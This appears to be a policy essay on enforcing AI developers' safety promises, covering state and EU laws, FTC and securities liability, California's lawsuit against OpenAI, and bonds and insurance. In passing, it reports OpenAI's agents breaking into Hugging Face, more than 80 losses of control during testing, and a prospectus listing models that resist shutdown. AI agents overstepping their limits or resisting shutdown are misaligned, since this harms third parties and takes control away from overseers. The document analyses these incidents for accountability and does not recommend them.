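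Only California's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft allowed $10 million. The amendments it lists also added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside specialist working on a test may be less protected than an employee. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits, which the final law omits.

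Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts this kind of use. But the state has to keep the summaries confidential, so the public could not use them to check whether Anthropic observed the wait.

A fine of $1 million is very small for these companies. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The total fine could be larger if a court counted each barred job as a separate violation, but a developer could argue that it broke its rule only once.

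New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, is similar to California's law but has somewhat higher penalties. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which SB 53 does not allow California to do. The Commission has had little time to use these powers, and it may not use them fully, given its reluctance to fine governments over their deficits.

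| Law | Enforcer | Does it require a number? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General | No, the developer describes its own thresholds | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General | No, the developer describes its own protocols | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Only through the code of practice, and the developer chooses the value | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

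The code of practice comes closest to a legal demand for a numerical rule because its signatories must define measurable risk tiers. But signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

These laws all contain numbers. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. These thresholds determine which companies have duties, but not when a company has to hold a model back.

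Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Audits should make breaches easier to find if the developer's framework is specific enough to show what counts as a breach. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing, even a good auditor can offer little more than an opinion on whether it was appropriate.

### Why a vague rule is safer for the company

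Suppose two developers each let researchers use a new model nine days after training it. The first had promised in its framework to wait 14 days, and the second had promised to wait "an appropriate period". The Attorney General needs a date and a job log to prove a violation by the first developer. To prove one by the second, the Attorney General has to show that nine days was inappropriate, and the developer can hire experts to testify that it was long enough. If the second developer had announced that it was keeping its promise, it could also plausibly claim the good-faith exemption.

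The two companies did the same thing, but only the one with the clear rule is in serious legal trouble. Any competent lawyer would therefore advise a developer to leave the number out. Larger fines strengthen this incentive to be vague. If the maximum were still $10 million, a precise promise would be ten times as risky as it is now, while a vague one would be hardly any riskier.

A developer may still publish a number to attract staff or customers who care about safety, or because it thinks regulators will be more lenient with a company that has a clear rule. But unless the law requires developers to be specific, it discourages them from publishing one.

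SB 53 is also weak on amendments. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. A company could apparently drop a 14-day wait internally, start using the model at once, and tell the public only after the 14 days would have ended. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this, because the old promise would still have been on the company's website at the time. A rule that required public notice a set period before any change took effect would remove the doubt.

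### Anthropic's two frameworks

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of this, writing that its Frontier Compliance Framework shows it will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real", meaning its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic has two documents, a compliance framework and the older Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it describes capability tiers and how the company protects its models' weights. Much of this overlaps with the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it published the framework, Anthropic said that the older policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond legal requirements or differ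 from them.

Mowshowitz's view of the motive is harder to confirm, and there are innocent explanations. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address, and officials can more easily check a document written to that list. Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy five times between February and July 2026. If that policy had been its legal framework, the statute would have required Anthropic to publish a justification for each material change.

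Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework weakens the promises that appear only in the policy, because the law requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into the Responsible Scaling Policy alone, skipping the wait would probably not violate that requirement. Falsely claiming to have waited might still be illegal, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to one document. To make the wait itself legally enforceable, Anthropic would have to add it to the compliance framework, and readers can check whether it does.

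### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads its customers, even if no statute required the company to promise anything. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that this could make the voluntary commitments AI companies made at the White House enforceable, because the companies made them in public.

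The FTC has used this power against technology companies for years, mostly over privacy. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and then seek fines if the company breaches it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and Facebook settled and accepted an order. Eight years later, in 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating that order.

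Safety promises also fit awkwardly under the FTC's deception standard, because the agency has to show that a statement would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A promise to keep agents out of other people's computers would probably qualify, since customers run those agents. It is less clear that the 14-day wait by Anthropic's researchers affects the choice of a customer who pays for Claude to edit spreadsheets.

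Investors have a different claim. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to prove intent or recklessness. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that Anthropic planned to list its shares on 16 November 2026. Anthropic announced the 14-day wait in an essay two weeks after that date, so investors suing over the wait would probably have to prove intent or recklessness.

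Such a claim also requires a financial loss. If Anthropic secretly skipped a wait that its rule required, built a better model sooner and became more valuable, its shareholders would gain from the breach. They would lose money only if the breach came out and the share price fell. Securities law may therefore deter a company from lying about its rule, but it compensates only shareholders, not the people the rule was meant to protect.

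A company can reduce this risk by promising investors little and warning them about many possible problems. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the 335-page filing was about risks, including models that resist being shut down. Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development unilaterally, but five weeks later it adopted the 14-day wait without requiring others to do the same. Anyone trying to enforce the wait through securities law would have to contend with a prospectus that promised less than the essay.

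### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The lawsuit is the best available test of whether a state can hold a developer to its statements about safety.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two old and general bodies of law. One bans unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public. The other covers public nuisances, which are conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies".

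These are assurances about safeguards in general. The opening paragraphs do not cite SB 53, the Preparedness Framework or any numerical threshold. The state therefore has to persuade a court that OpenAI's monitoring was not "robust". If OpenAI had promised that a person would review every serious alert within an hour, the state could have checked the records to see whether it kept that promise.

The case is undecided, and OpenAI disputes it. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

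A lawsuit can punish a breach of a short wait, but it will almost never come soon enough to stop one. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The Attorney General announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and filed the suit 118 days after the disclosure. That was quick for a government, but long enough for eight consecutive 14-day waits.

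The investigation also shows that a subpoena can produce new evidence but may leave gaps. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an NPR report, notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. These were the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. The state complains that the rest of what it received was mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A rule that specifies in advance which logs the enforcer will receive would leave the two sides less to dispute.

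The fines could be tiny or very large. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two named OpenAI entities would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it counted a million misled customers instead, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an injunction ordering the company to change its practices. The injunction may matter most for a rule about AI systems because it could contain precise terms that the company never chose to publish, and disobeying it would be contempt of court.

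Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length on how dangerous AI is, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the state because they must show they lost money or property.

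Both complaints draw on what the companies have admitted, which is fair but gives developers another reason to publish less. A company that investigates its own incidents and reports 80 of them gives a prosecutor more material than one that never investigates. Enforcers can reduce this problem by asking for lower penalties when a company promptly reports its own breach, and much higher ones when someone else finds it.

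### Boards, customers, insurers and bonds

Private arrangements can be faster than courts. Most of those that would enforce a safety threshold do not exist yet.

| Means | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Boards and trustees | A safety committee at OpenAI, and a trust at Anthropic that helps choose directors | A veto that the company's owners cannot override |
| Customer contracts | Ordinary sales contracts | A refund or a right to leave if the developer breaks its safety rule |
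| Insurance | Cover for ordinary business risks | Cover that depends on keeping the rule |
| Forfeitable bonds | Bonds in other industries, such as coal mining | A bond behind an AI developer's rule |

OpenAI's committee has the firmest legal basis. When California cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that provides for an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The committee sees internal evidence and can halt a release before any harm occurs, which a court cannot easily do. But its members are OpenAI directors, and news reports on the delays of 2026 attributed the decisions to the company without mentioning the committee. A numerical rule would make such a body more useful,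 since a director who waived a clear threshold would have to explain why.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who hold no shares in the company. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he regards as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust chooses directors, which is also a slow way to influence a decision that the company has to make within 14 days. The trust could matter more for amendments if Anthropic required the trust's consent before loosening a rule.

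Large customers have more leverage. The New Republic reports that two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. At the third-quarter rate, that is over $3 billion a quarter. A contract could let either of them leave without penalty if an evaluator found a breach. But customers usually want the newest model as soon as possible, so they would have little reason to enforce a delay, though they might well insist on a limit on how often agents exceed their instructions. SpaceX might be an exception, because it also develops AI and might welcome a long delay for a rival.

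A more basic limit on insurance is that the entire industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, a warning that the nonprofits' complaint cites from Anthropic's amended prospectus. An insurer could still cover the first $1 billion of losses and cancel the policy if the developer broke its rule. That would give the insurer a reason to inspect the logs, but no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $100 billion, since it would pay the same amount for either.

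A bond avoids this problem because its size does not depend on the harm. American coal companies have to post one before they mine, and they get it back after restoring the land. For the 14-day wait, Anthropic could deposit $1 billion with an escrow agent, who would pay it out if the evaluator published a finding that Anthropic had broken the rule. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so it could easily afford the deposit. If the deposit earned interest, the bond would cost Anthropic almost nothing as long as it kept the rule.

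Regulators let some large coal companies replace the deposit with their own promise to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The developer therefore has to hand over the money at the start. The money should not go to the evaluator after a breach, because an evaluator who would earn $1 billion by reporting a breach is not independent. Anthropic will sometimes dispute a finding, so the contract needs an arbitrator with a deadline, say 30 days. Even with a dispute, the company would then lose money within about two months of the breach, well before most lawsuits begin.

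### Flexibility or a legal floor

The Cato Institute argues for relying on voluntary commitments. AI changes quickly, and companies can revise their own controls faster than a legislature can revise a statute. Under the White House agreement, companies choose their own auditors, who do not need a government licence, which avoids the delays licensing tends to cause. An audit may also reveal a faulty process before anyone is hurt. If something goes wrong, Cato expects the audit record to help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

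Cato acknowledges that the agreement would not bind a new company that never signed it, and that smaller companies had no say in the terms. The agreement does not specify what makes controls "robust", who decides, or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. It also does not limit the sanctions that the government may impose, and Cato worries that officials could punish a company they dislike with little justification.

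That last concern is a good argument for a statute, which can specify the offence, the maximum penalty and the right to appeal. An informal agreement leaves these to whoever holds office.

Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are not enough. He wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and leaves states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep existing liability for harm, so that a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had complied with the AI law. Mowshowitz agrees about liability but thinks it is not enough on its own.

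A legal floor would face political opposition. Several industry groups opposed even SB 53, and the Consumer Technology Association urged the governor to veto it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom partly justified signing it by citing the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies can reasonably object to answering to several states at once, but that objection would not apply to a single federal law.

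Cato's point about flexibility seems strongest against a law that sets the measure and threshold. Legislators would probably choose badly, and a test they wrote into a statute could saturate before the law took effect. The point is much weaker against a law that requires each developer to publish its own measure, threshold and response, and fines developers that don't. Such a law would remove much of the incentive to be vague, because leaving out the number would itself be a violation.

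Developers might respond by setting numbers so lenient that they never affect a deployment decision. A law could deal with this through what contract scholars call a penalty default, a term unpleasant enough to push the parties to write an acceptable one of their own, which applies if they don't. For example, the law could make every developer wait 60 days unless an agency had approved the developer's own rule. Anthropic would then have a reason to propose its 14 days and show that they were enough. The default has to be stricter than what developers would offer voluntarily, since a default of five days would give nobody a reason to promise 14.
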